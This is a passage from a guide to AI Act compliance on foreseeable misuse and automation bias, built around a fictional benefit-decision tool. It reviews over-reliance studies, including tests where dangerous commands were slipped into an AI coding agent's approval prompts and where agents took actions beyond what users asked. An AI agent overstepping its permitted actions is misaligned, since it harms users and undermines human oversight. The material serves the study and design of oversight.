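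After Robert Williams later sued, Detroit agreed in a settlement that officers may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo line-up. Indiana passed a similar law, and more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using the technology. After the rules tightened, Detroit's police ran only nine searches in a year, one of which produced a lead, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Bad publicity may explain part of the drop. Still, the new rule prohibits a specific action instead of relying on officers to restrain themselves, as the old warning did. The ACLU told the US government that such warnings were widespread and had failed to prevent harm.

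### Building the list step by step

The provider should first write down the intended purpose, narrowly enough that some uses clearly fall outside it. "Supports staff with benefit decisions" excludes very little. A better version for the benefit tool would be "Recommends granting or refusing a first application to a trained caseworker, who reads the whole file before deciding." This excludes renewals, fraud investigations, staff assessment, and decisions made by untrained staff or without reading the whole file. A narrow purpose makes foreseeable misuses easier to see, but it doesn't reduce the provider's duties, because most of the uses it excludes still count as foreseeable misuses.

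The second step is to list everyone who can interact with the system or its output, and what each of them wants. The caseworker has a quota and hears more complaints about delays than about wrong refusals. The manager needs figures for annual reviews, the fraud unit wants leads, and the finance director wants to spend less. Applicants want the benefit, and their advisers learn what gets an application approved. Job descriptions are a poor guide because they leave out most of the pressures that lead to misuse.

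Next, the provider breaks the work into steps and asks at each one whether someone could skip it, use its output for something else or enter wrong data. With the benefit tool, a clerk enters the application, the tool scores it, a caseworker reads the file and decides, and the authority sends a letter. The score stays in a database, where anyone with access can look it up, which is how the manager found it. If the form rejects an empty income field, a clerk in a hurry will type zero.

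The next step is to search for what has already gone wrong elsewhere. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) combined three public databases (the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor) and found 9,001 incidents since 2016. One of its categories, "overreliance and unsafe use", would be a sensible place for a provider to start. But the databases depend on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and overrepresent those involving large, English-speaking companies. The companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents that the study matched to company filings. Finding nothing about benefit tools in Portugal is therefore very weak evidence that nothing has happened there. Court rulings, ombudsman reports and complaints about the provider's earlier products can fill some of the gaps.

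The provider should also talk to users and affected people. Under Recital 65, the provider should involve experts and external stakeholders, when relevant, in choosing measures, and they are at least as useful for finding misuses. Caseworkers may not admit to skipping files, but they might describe what a new colleague learns to skip in the first month. A welfare charity, which sees the decisions applicants receive, might notice that every refusal letter from one office gives the same reason.

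Finally, the provider records which misuses it left out and why. It may have judged that nobody could predict the misuse, that neither design nor information would help, or that another entry already covers it. These reasons can stop being valid when circumstances change. For example, the provider might leave out landlords asking tenants for their scores, on the grounds that applicants never see them, but the authority might later print scores on its letters. Monitoring can also invalidate a reason, since Article 9(2)(c) covers unforeseen risks once they appear in the data.

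### What each method finds and misses

A provider can do all this with interviews and a spreadsheet, but several established methods make it harder to overlook things.

IEC 62366-1, the usability standard for medical devices, builds on task analysis, the step-by-step breakdown described above, by looking for use errors. A use error is something a user does or fails to do that produces an unintended result. The standard separates use errors from "abnormal use", meaning deliberate violations that the maker could not reasonably prevent through the user interface. That distinction makes sense for an infusion pump, but an AI provider that applied the method unchanged could dismiss the manager's ranking as abnormal use and never list it.

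The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry. A team applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "part of", "late" and "other than", to each step of a process. For the step in which the caseworker reads the file, "no" suggests a caseworker who doesn't open it, "part of" suggests one who reads only the first page, and "late" suggests one who decides first and then reads the file for reasons to agree. Applying "other than" to the caseworker's view of the score should lead the team to consider the manager.

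STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, was developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts define the losses and hazards, map who controls what, look for unsafe control actions and work out what could cause them, according to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025). *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) says the usual causes for human operators include missing or unclear feedback, a wrong idea of how the system behaves, and faulty instructions. In the benefit tool, the caseworker controls what happens to a recommendation, and the manager controls the caseworker through quotas and reviews. The caseworker gets no feedback on a wrong refusal unless the applicant appeals. The ranking is an unsafe control action by the manager even if the software works correctly, because it discourages caseworkers from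 correcting the tool.

In red-teaming, people try to make a working system misbehave. A red team could submit hundreds of invented applications to the benefit tool to find out which phrases improve the score.

| Method | Finds best | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Task and use-error analysis | Slips, skipped steps and misread screens | Deliberate misuse, and people who never use the screen |
| HAZOP | Variations on each step, including dull ones | Steps the team forgot to write down |
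| STPA | Problems between people, departments and software that all work as designed | Little in principle, but teams may not finish |
| Red-teaming | Deliberate manipulation and surprising inputs | Habits that form over months under a quota |

There is little evidence for choosing between these methods. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) compares methods for control rooms that operate ships from shore. One is FMEA (failure modes and effects analysis), which looks at how each part can fail and resembles AESIA's component-by-component procedure. With published extensions, FMEA could address human operators but not hazards that arise when a system works as designed. HAZOP, also with extensions, could address both. The paper recommends combining methods, such as a technical one with a human factors one. Its comparison relies on expert judgement about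 which topics each method can address and doesn't assess how well the method addresses them.

STPA's reputation for finding software problems that older methods miss comes partly from its developers, Leveson and Thomas. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) agrees that harms from AI arise through interactions between technology, people and institutions, but argues that STPA needs adapting for AI systems. The method is also laborious, because the number of items to analyse can grow exponentially.

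A small provider will probably get the best value from task analysis with HAZOP guide words. It could add a short STPA exercise on the relationship between manager, caseworker and tool, where the guide words are weakest, and leave red-teaming until there is a working system to attack.

### The benefit tool's misuse list

The provider of the benefit tool could end up with a list like this.

| Misuse | Cause | Hazardous situation | Harm |
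|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker approves refusals without opening the file | Daily quota; most recommendations are right | Nobody compares a wrong recommendation with the evidence | Entitled applicant loses the benefit |
| Manager ranks caseworkers by score | Need for performance figures; open access to the database | Caseworkers who correct the tool look lenient | Careful caseworker loses a promotion |
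| Clerk types zero for an unknown income | The form rejects empty fields | The tool scores false information | Entitled applicant loses the benefit |
| Fraud unit treats low scores as suspicion | No tool of its own | An investigator opens a case without other evidence | Innocent applicant faces an intrusive investigation |
| Authority runs the tool on existing recipients | Pressure to cut spending | The tool scores people unlike those in its tests | Entitled recipient loses income |
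| Caseworker has a chatbot write the refusal letter | Letters take time | The letter gives a plausible but invented reason | Applicant appeals on the wrong point, or not at all |
| Adviser tailors answers to raise the score | Word spreads about what works | The tool recommends a grant based on misleading answers | Applicant later has to repay money already spent |

Over-reliance by a caseworker who has read the file isn't in the table, because it belongs on the list of hazards of normal use. The provider should cross-reference that entry to the table's first row, since a change to the screen could affect both.

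The table includes the chatbot row because the Act's definition covers interaction with other AI systems. This misuse is also easy to miss, because the benefit tool does nothing unusual, the caseworker is only trying to save time, and the authority may not know that anyone is using a chatbot. Yet the invented reason could prevent the applicant, the one person with a strong motive to challenge a wrong refusal, from spotting the mistake.

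The fraud unit's use and the checks on existing recipients raise a further legal question, because a deployer that changes a system's purpose can sometimes take on a provider's duties. The original provider still has to list both uses, since a public authority under financial pressure could easily adopt either with a score it already has.

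## Predicting where people will rely too much on the output

The provider also has to predict where people who do their job properly will defer to the output. A caseworker may read the whole file and still approve a wrong refusal, which a list of misuses won't cover. Psychologists have studied this deference since the 1990s, at first mainly in aviation. Their results are good enough to base predictions on, though they conflict more than the Act's brief mention of automation bias suggests.

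### Commission, omission and complacency

Automation bias causes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines both for clinical work.

A caseworker who approves a wrong refusal makes an error of commission. An error of omission is missing something because the tool didn't flag it. For example, an applicant's file may contain an eviction notice that entitles her to an emergency payment. If the tool doesn't look for such notices, a caseworker who expects it to point out anything unusual will miss this one. Providers can easily leave omissions out of their analysis because there is no wrong output to count, and the tool's recommendation on the benefit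 itself may even have been right.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated both errors in 1999, in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* They had people monitor a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. People with the aid missed events that it failed to announce, and they did worse on the monitoring task than people without it. They also followed the aid's wrong instructions when reliable instruments contradicted them.

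Complacency is a related failing in which people stop monitoring a system because it has been reliable. Automation bias occurs in the decision itself, when someone uses the output in place of their own judgement. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and explained both as problems of attention. According to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they are under mental strain.

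On the attention account, over-reliance can seem fairly reasonable to the person doing it. A caseworker who checks the benefit tool's refusals finds nothing wrong nine times out of ten. If the errors are spread randomly, the chance that ten refusals in a row are correct is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A conscientious new caseworker could easily check her first ten files, find no mistakes and conclude that she is wasting her time.

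People can also rely too much on a tool while paying attention. The caseworker who noticed the contradictory payslip deferred to the tool because she thought it was more likely to be right than she was. A provider should predict inattention and deference separately, because a quiet office with light workloads might prevent the first without reducing the second.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

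The best-known measurement comes from mammography. In an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and rated them on a standard scale. Beside each image they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had simulated. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

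| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These numbers compare radiologists' results with right advice to their results with wrong advice. Right advice helps, so part of the gap is the loss of that help, and only the rest is harm from the wrong advice. Measuring the harm alone requires a group that gets no advice.

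Recent trials with language models have found smaller effects. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

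Doctors with the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with error-free ones. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, averaged over all six cases, but both groups received sound advice in three of them. If the whole loss came from the other three, the doctors lost an average of about 28 points on the cases with a planted error. The faulty advice lowered scores even though the doctors had taken the course, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

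This trial also had no group without AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) included one. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but displayed its suggestions in only some of them. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors made the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden. The doctors would therefore probably have made most of the errors in the first group anyway, and a provider that looked only at the first figure would wrongly attribute all of them to over-reliance.

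The remaining difference of 17 points was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show whether the assistant caused any over-reliance. The experiment also used unusually hard cases, and one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. Overall, the assistant was useful. Doctors who saw its suggestions included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it.

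Results from larger samples are consistent with the trial in Pakistan. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which parts of an image the AI had relied on did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

### When people follow advice selectively or reject it

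Other researchers have looked for automation bias and not found it. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, in which people did not follow an algorithm's prediction more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, people followed advice more when it matched a stereotype about the group concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

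The civil servants in the third experiment did not show selective adherence. The paper suggests that a recent scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm. If that is right, selective adherence may return as memories of the scandal fade.

Their result is less reassuring for a provider than it sounds, because they count automation bias only when people wrongly defer to a tool more readily than to a person. A caseworker who would wrongly defer to a senior colleague just as readily as to the benefit tool shows no automation bias by this measure, but she still approves the wrong refusal. Under the Act, relying too much on the output matters even if people would rely just as much on a colleague.

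*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) shows selective reliance in more detail. In the study, 46 physicians, nearly all dermatologists, answered questions alone and then again after seeing an AI answer with links to its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

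Physicians who had the right answer gave it up more often when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one. They kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source appeared to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. These groups are small, and the researchers didn't assign the perceived support at random, so harder questions may explain some of the difference.

Chanda and colleagues say this is not automation bias, which they would expect to reduce resistance to wrong advice almost to zero. That is a very high bar for calling something automation bias. Overall, their physicians gave up a correct answer in about a third of the cases where the AI contradicted it, which surely counts as over-reliance under the Act. The physicians had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, whereas the benefit tool's caseworkers see the recommendation first, so they may resist wrong recommendations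 less.

People can also rely on a system too little. *Automation bias in the AI Act* describes algorithm aversion as the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm is more accurate. In experiments from 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people became less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if they had also seen it outperform a human.

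The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found something similar among professionals (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). In the summer of 2023, 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Germany and Italy chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some participants decided alone. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told them which kind they had and warned them that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. Participants earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

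Participants didn't follow either AI much. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, slightly better than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the grades. The paper calls this algorithm aversion.

The generic AI still caused discrimination. Participants who decided alone slightly favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. Weak reliance over many decisions was enough to change who got the job or loan. The warning did not prevent this, and participants were no less influenced by the generic AI than by the fair one. The Joint Research Centre (2025) said it hoped its full report would inform future standards. Providers can already conclude from it that a low rate of agreement with the output does not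 prove that oversight works.

The paper also concludes that participants followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. This may be agreement rather than deference, since the participants' own preferences had about the same influence on their choices with or without AI. A recruiter who prefers men will often agree with an AI that prefers men, even if she ignores its grades.

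*Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) reports a much higher figure. An experiment at the University of Washington suggests why results on hiring can differ so widely. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, and the four qualified candidates had equal credentials, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. An AI recommendation could therefore easily determine which of the four they picked. The Joint Research Centre's applicants differed in education, income and interview score, which gave participants their own reasons to disagree with the AI.

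Medical studies conflict in a similar way. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists mostly relied on their own judgement rather than AI when classifying skin images, the kind of task they knew best.

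Some evidence from real clinics is reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that doctors weren't copying the chatbot. But nobody had planted errors in the assessments, so the trial can't show how many errors the doctors would have caught.

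Differences in conditions explain most of the conflicting results. People tend to defer to a system when they have no firm answer of their own and can't easily check its answer. They are more likely to rely on it selectively when they already hold a view, or when the output comes with something that looks like evidence. They tend to reject its advice when they have seen it fail or believe they can judge the case better themselves. In interviews, the Joint Research Centre's participants were happy for AI to analyse data but doubted that it could judge an interview. A caseworker could therefore accept the benefit tool's income calculation without question but ignore its assessment of whether an applicant is genuinely looking for work.

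### How often people approve an AI agent's actions

Many AI agents ask a person to approve each action, such as editing a file or sending an email. A coding agent is not usually a high-risk system, but approving its actions resembles the caseworker's job because the requests are frequent and similar, nearly all are harmless, and saying yes takes one click. Companies also keep records of what users do, so agents are one of the few sources of evidence from everyday work.

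Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That doesn't prove over-reliance, because most of the requests are safe. A controlled study that Anthropic paid for provides better evidence. In it, 1,053 professional testers worked on coding tasks, and at some point in each session a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary one in the approval prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

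Anthropic has an interest in these figures, since it used them to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a destroyed file would not have harmed them, so people protecting their own work would probably catch more. The decline over a session is harder to explain this way, because the testers had just as little to lose at the start.

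The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They evidently don't approve everything they are shown, though attention may not explain the whole difference, because plans give people more to disagree with.

People without a software background also allow many overreaching actions by AI agents. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action separately allowed about 40% of those seven, while a group that set rules in advance allowed about 60%. The second group had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they usually approved the action.

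Frequent prompts also lead people to turn approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. The reports cover only failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often approval works.

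Some users who stop approving each step may be supervising in a different way. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same period, they went from interrupting about 5% of its steps to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving everything in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. That can work for a programmer who sees the error and can undo it, but it would not work for the benefit tool, because the applicant has already lost the money by the time a wrong refusal becomes visible.

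### What makes over-reliance worse

People tend to stop checking a system when they notice few of its errors, even if it makes many. The simulated mammography product was wrong in 30% of the later cases, yet it misled even very experienced radiologists.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) shows that feedback may not be enough to prevent over-reliance. In its first experiment, 105 doctors each treated 60 imaginary patients. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors learned each patient's outcome immediately, but they still gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and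 51 for the second, when the correct rating for both was 50. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the doctors failed to realise it.

Because the doctors followed the labels, they saw more recoveries among the patients who were predicted to recover, which seemed to confirm the labels. Caseworkers who use the benefit tool get feedback only from appeals, and they may take the lack of an appeal as proof that the tool was right.

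**Workload and time pressure.** Parasuraman and Manzey's review and the declining refusals in Anthropic's study both support the view that workload and time pressure contribute to over-reliance. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115. These developers said that time pressure affected how closely they examined an agent's actions, as did trust, the importance of the task and the consequences of a mistake. The paper warns designers not to treat repeated approval as a preference, since it may only mean that the user is tired.

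People are more likely to defer to an output when it is harder to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. A caseworker can check a date of birth in seconds, but she may have to read a year of invoices to check a self-employed applicant's income. She will probably check income less often, although the tool is more likely to be wrong about it.

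**Low expertise.** In the mammography experiment, experience reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, professors accepted 65.8% of AI diagnoses that contradicted their own, compared with about 80% for junior residents and 84% for senior residents. But clinicians who changed their diagnosis to match the AI's were correct in 95.9% of cases, while those who rejected the AI's diagnosis were correct in only 31.7%. A provider shouldn't treat a high rate of agreement as over-reliance without knowing how often the system was right.

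Experience with the tool can increase overreliance, unlike expertise in the task, which tends to reduce it. Long-standing users of Claude Code approve more of its actions without looking at them. The provider should therefore expect overreliance both from new caseworkers who don't know benefit law and from those who have used the tool for a year without seeing it fail.

EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the EU institutions' data protection supervisor, says that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to be right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. The paper supports this with reasoning and examples but doesn't measure the effect. The Joint Research Centre's interviews lend it some support, since participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. The manager's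 ranking would give the authority's caseworkers a concrete reason to fear the consequences of overriding the system.

People's stated views of AI are poor predictors of how they will use it. The nurses in the pilot study trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. Among the doctors who tested the imaginary drug, neither a positive attitude to AI nor the perceived reliability of the labels predicted who would follow them. A provider therefore learns little about how caseworkers will use the benefit tool by asking whether they trust it.

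### A checklist applied to the benefit tool

*Automation bias in the AI Act* suggests that standards could include a checklist of the causes of automation bias, verified by psychologists. Until one exists, the provider can write its own. The provider should answer each question on the checklist separately for every type of output and user, because a single answer for the whole system would hide important differences between them. It should also turn each answer into a prediction that could prove false.

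| Question | Answer for the benefit tool | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| How often will users find out that the output was wrong? | Only after an appeal | Caseworkers will check fewer refusals after several months than in their first weeks |
| How much more work is checking than accepting? | One click to accept; long files for self-employed applicants | Caseworkers will miss more wrong refusals of self-employed applicants than of employees |
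| What else competes for attention? | A daily quota | They will miss more late in the day and before deadlines |
| Can users reach an answer without the system? | Experienced staff can; new staff often can't | New staff will miss more, but experienced staff will miss some too |
| What happens to someone who overrides the output? | A low place in the manager's ranking | Overrides will fall after the ranking begins, including correct ones |
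| What does the system leave out? | Emergency payments and other benefits | Caseworkers will overlook entitlements that the tool doesn't mention |
| Does the output come with apparent evidence? | A list of reasons beside each score | Caseworkers will miss more when a wrong refusal has a plausible reason |
| Does the output match what users already believe? | Possibly, for groups with a reputation for fraud | Caseworkers will question refusals of those applicants less |
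| Where will users think they know better? | Judgements about effort or honesty | They will reject some correct recommendations, especially after a publicised error |

The evidence for these predictions varies in strength. The predictions about new staff and plausible reasons follow directly from experiments, although those involved doctors. The quota prediction has both laboratory and everyday evidence. The predictions about stereotypes are less certain, since Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found the effect in one experiment but not in the next. The prediction about the ranking rests mainly on common sense, but the provider should take it seriously because one manager could influence every caseworker in an office.

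The experiments are a much better guide to where over-reliance will be worst than to how large it will be, so the provider has to measure its size using its own tool and real caseworkers. It should not copy a percentage from an experiment into its risk file. The mammography results do not imply that inexperienced caseworkers will catch 19.8% of wrong refusals, because the task, error rate and consequences differ, and the radiologists had no quota.

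Several causes can also act on the same file. For example, a self-employed applicant's wrong refusal might reach a new caseworker late on a Friday, with a plausible reason attached. Every cause in the first half of the checklist would then make the caseworker more likely to approve the refusal. If the provider can study only a few situations closely, it should start with files like this one, even if they are a small share of the 2,000 refusals. An average over all files could make the oversight look better than it is for the people most likely to be refused wrongly.

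## Testing for automation bias before release

A provider can measure how often caseworkers accept wrong refusals by giving them a set of wrong refusals and counting how many they accept. Draft prEN 18229-3, the planned European standard on human oversight, has a clause on this, listed in the table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) as 5.5.2, "Testing for automation bias". The clause takes up less than a page, so it is unlikely to set out a full test method. DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, so the wording may still change.

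In its guide on human oversight, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to show whether its users notice. A wrong output placed among normal ones in this way is a seeded error. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before going live and later for training. In one of the guide's examples, which is similar to the benefit tool, a system that helps award aid to families proposes an amount that doesn't fit a family's income and needs. The official has to spot the mistake, mark it and enter the right range.

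The guide doesn't specify how many errors to seed or what share of them people should catch. It also leaves the testing to the deployer, but the provider has to settle its oversight measures before the system goes on sale, so the provider needs its own test.

### Designing the test

The participants should be new and experienced caseworkers from the kind of authority that will buy the tool. They should use the real screen and work to their normal quota. The files can be closed applications with the names removed, so that no decision in the test affects a real applicant.

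Someone has to establish the right answer for each file, preferably specialists who haven't seen the tool's recommendation. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) took particular care over this in *EduPanel*, which tests an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos alone and then again with the AI's scores. The researchers had changed some of those scores by at least two points on a five-point scale to create errors. They later discarded 8 of the 34 seeded errors because the experts had no clear consensus on the right score or because nobody could have spotted the error from the video alone. Keeping those eight would have meant counting people as over-reliant for missing errors they had no fair chance of catching.

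The errors also have to look natural. Airports have dealt with this in threat image projection, which adds pictures of fictional weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes giveaways such as a weapon that seems to pass through the heel of a shoe. If the provider of the benefit tool just switched some recommendations from "grant" to "refuse", the reasons beside the score might not match, and many of the errors would be too obvious. The best seeded errors are mistakes that the tool made during development.

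The error rate should be realistic too, which for the benefit tool means that about one refusal in ten is wrong.

Finally, the test needs a control group of caseworkers, chosen at random from the participants, who decide the same files without the tool. Dong and colleagues instead had each person decide first alone and then with the AI. This design needs fewer people, but it may make them resist wrong advice more than they would in normal use.

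A control group is also the only good way to measure errors of omission, such as overlooking the eviction notice. The provider could include similar files and compare how often each group notices what the tool left out.

### What to measure

The results in this table are invented. H is the share of wrong recommendations that caseworkers reject (40%), and F is the share of correct ones they reject (5%).

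| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Wrong outputs accepted ÷ wrong outputs shown | 60% |
| Under-reliance | Right outputs rejected ÷ right outputs shown | 5% |
| Unaided error | Control group's wrong refusals ÷ its decisions on the same applicants | 20% |
| Excess error | Over-reliance − unaided error | 40 points |
| Sensitivity (d′) | z(H) − z(F) | 1.39 |
| Response bias (c) | −½ × [z(H) + z(F)] | 0.95 |

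The provider needs to measure both over-reliance and under-reliance, because a caseworker who rejected all of the tool's advice would have a perfect score on over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) covers both by defining appropriate reliance as people being able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Some researchers add the two rates together or take their ratio, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). Combining them would be a poor choice for the benefit tool, because an error that leaves an applicant without rent money is not equivalent to one that loses the authority money.

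The excess error is the error that the tool adds. In the example, caseworkers would have wrongly refused 20% of these applicants without the tool, so the tool accounts for 40 of the 60 percentage points.

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying it to people who check AI outputs. Two measures from the theory are sensitivity, which is how well people can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias, which is how readily they report an error. The approach can cover unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, but someone has to choose a standard of fairness first.

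The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, in standard deviations. So z(50%) is 0, z(40%) is −0.25 and z(5%) is −1.64. Sensitivity is −0.25 + 1.64 = 1.39, where 0 would mean that caseworkers reject right and wrong recommendations equally often. The response bias of 0.95 is positive, so caseworkers lean towards accepting recommendations. Neither measure can be calculated if H or F is exactly 0% or 100%, so it is easier to calculate them from all caseworkers' decisions together than for each caseworker.

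These two measures are most useful for comparing designs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies them to AI models that check recommendations, points out that accuracy can change because the checker has become better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones or because it has become more suspicious. Suppose the provider adds a warning to the screen and caseworkers then catch 60% of wrong refusals, up from 40%. If they also reject 13% of the right ones, up from 5%, d′ is still about 1.4, and the warning has only made them more suspicious. If they still reject 5%, d′ has risen to 1.90, and they have become better at spotting errors.

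A simpler measure is how often people change their answer after seeing the AI's, but it can be misleading. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones after getting AI support. In 33 of those cases the AI had given the correct diagnosis, so the clinicians can't have been following its recommendation. Only the other 13 could be over-reliance, so counting all 46 would have overstated it more than threefold.

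The pilot study of nurses showed that questionnaires about trust cannot replace counting people's decisions. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people who accepted more of the AI's biased advice tended to rate it as more helpful, but the correlation was only 0.43.

### How many decisions and caseworkers

Suppose the provider wants to know the over-reliance rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. It first needs a rough guess at the answer, because a rate near 50% takes more data to pin down than one near 0% or 100%. Here the guess is 60%, perhaps from a small pilot. If every decision were independent, the number of decisions needed would be:

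n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e² = 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.05² = 368.8

In this formula, p is the guess, e is the margin of error, and 1.96 is used because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. Rounding up gives 369 decisions. Only decisions on seeded errors count towards this number, because decisions on correct recommendations don't show how often people accept wrong ones.

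The decisions are not independent, however, because each caseworker makes several. A caseworker who never opens a file will accept every seeded error, so her twelfth decision adds almost no information to her first. The intraclass correlation measures this dependence as the share of the variation in decisions that comes from differences between caseworkers. It ranges from 0, where a caseworker's decision on one file doesn't help predict her decision on the next, to 1, where each caseworker accepts either all the errors or none.

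With 12 seeded errors per caseworker and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the provider has to multiply its sample by a "design effect":

1 + (12 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.55

It therefore needs 369 × 1.55 = 572 decisions. Dividing by 12 gives 47.7, or 48 caseworkers.

The correlation of 0.05 is the least certain number here. If some caseworkers read everything and others read nothing, it could easily be 0.2, and the provider would need 99 caseworkers instead of 48. The guess of 60% matters much less, since the most cautious guess, 50%, would only raise the number to 50. The provider should estimate the correlation in its pilot and check it again in the final results.

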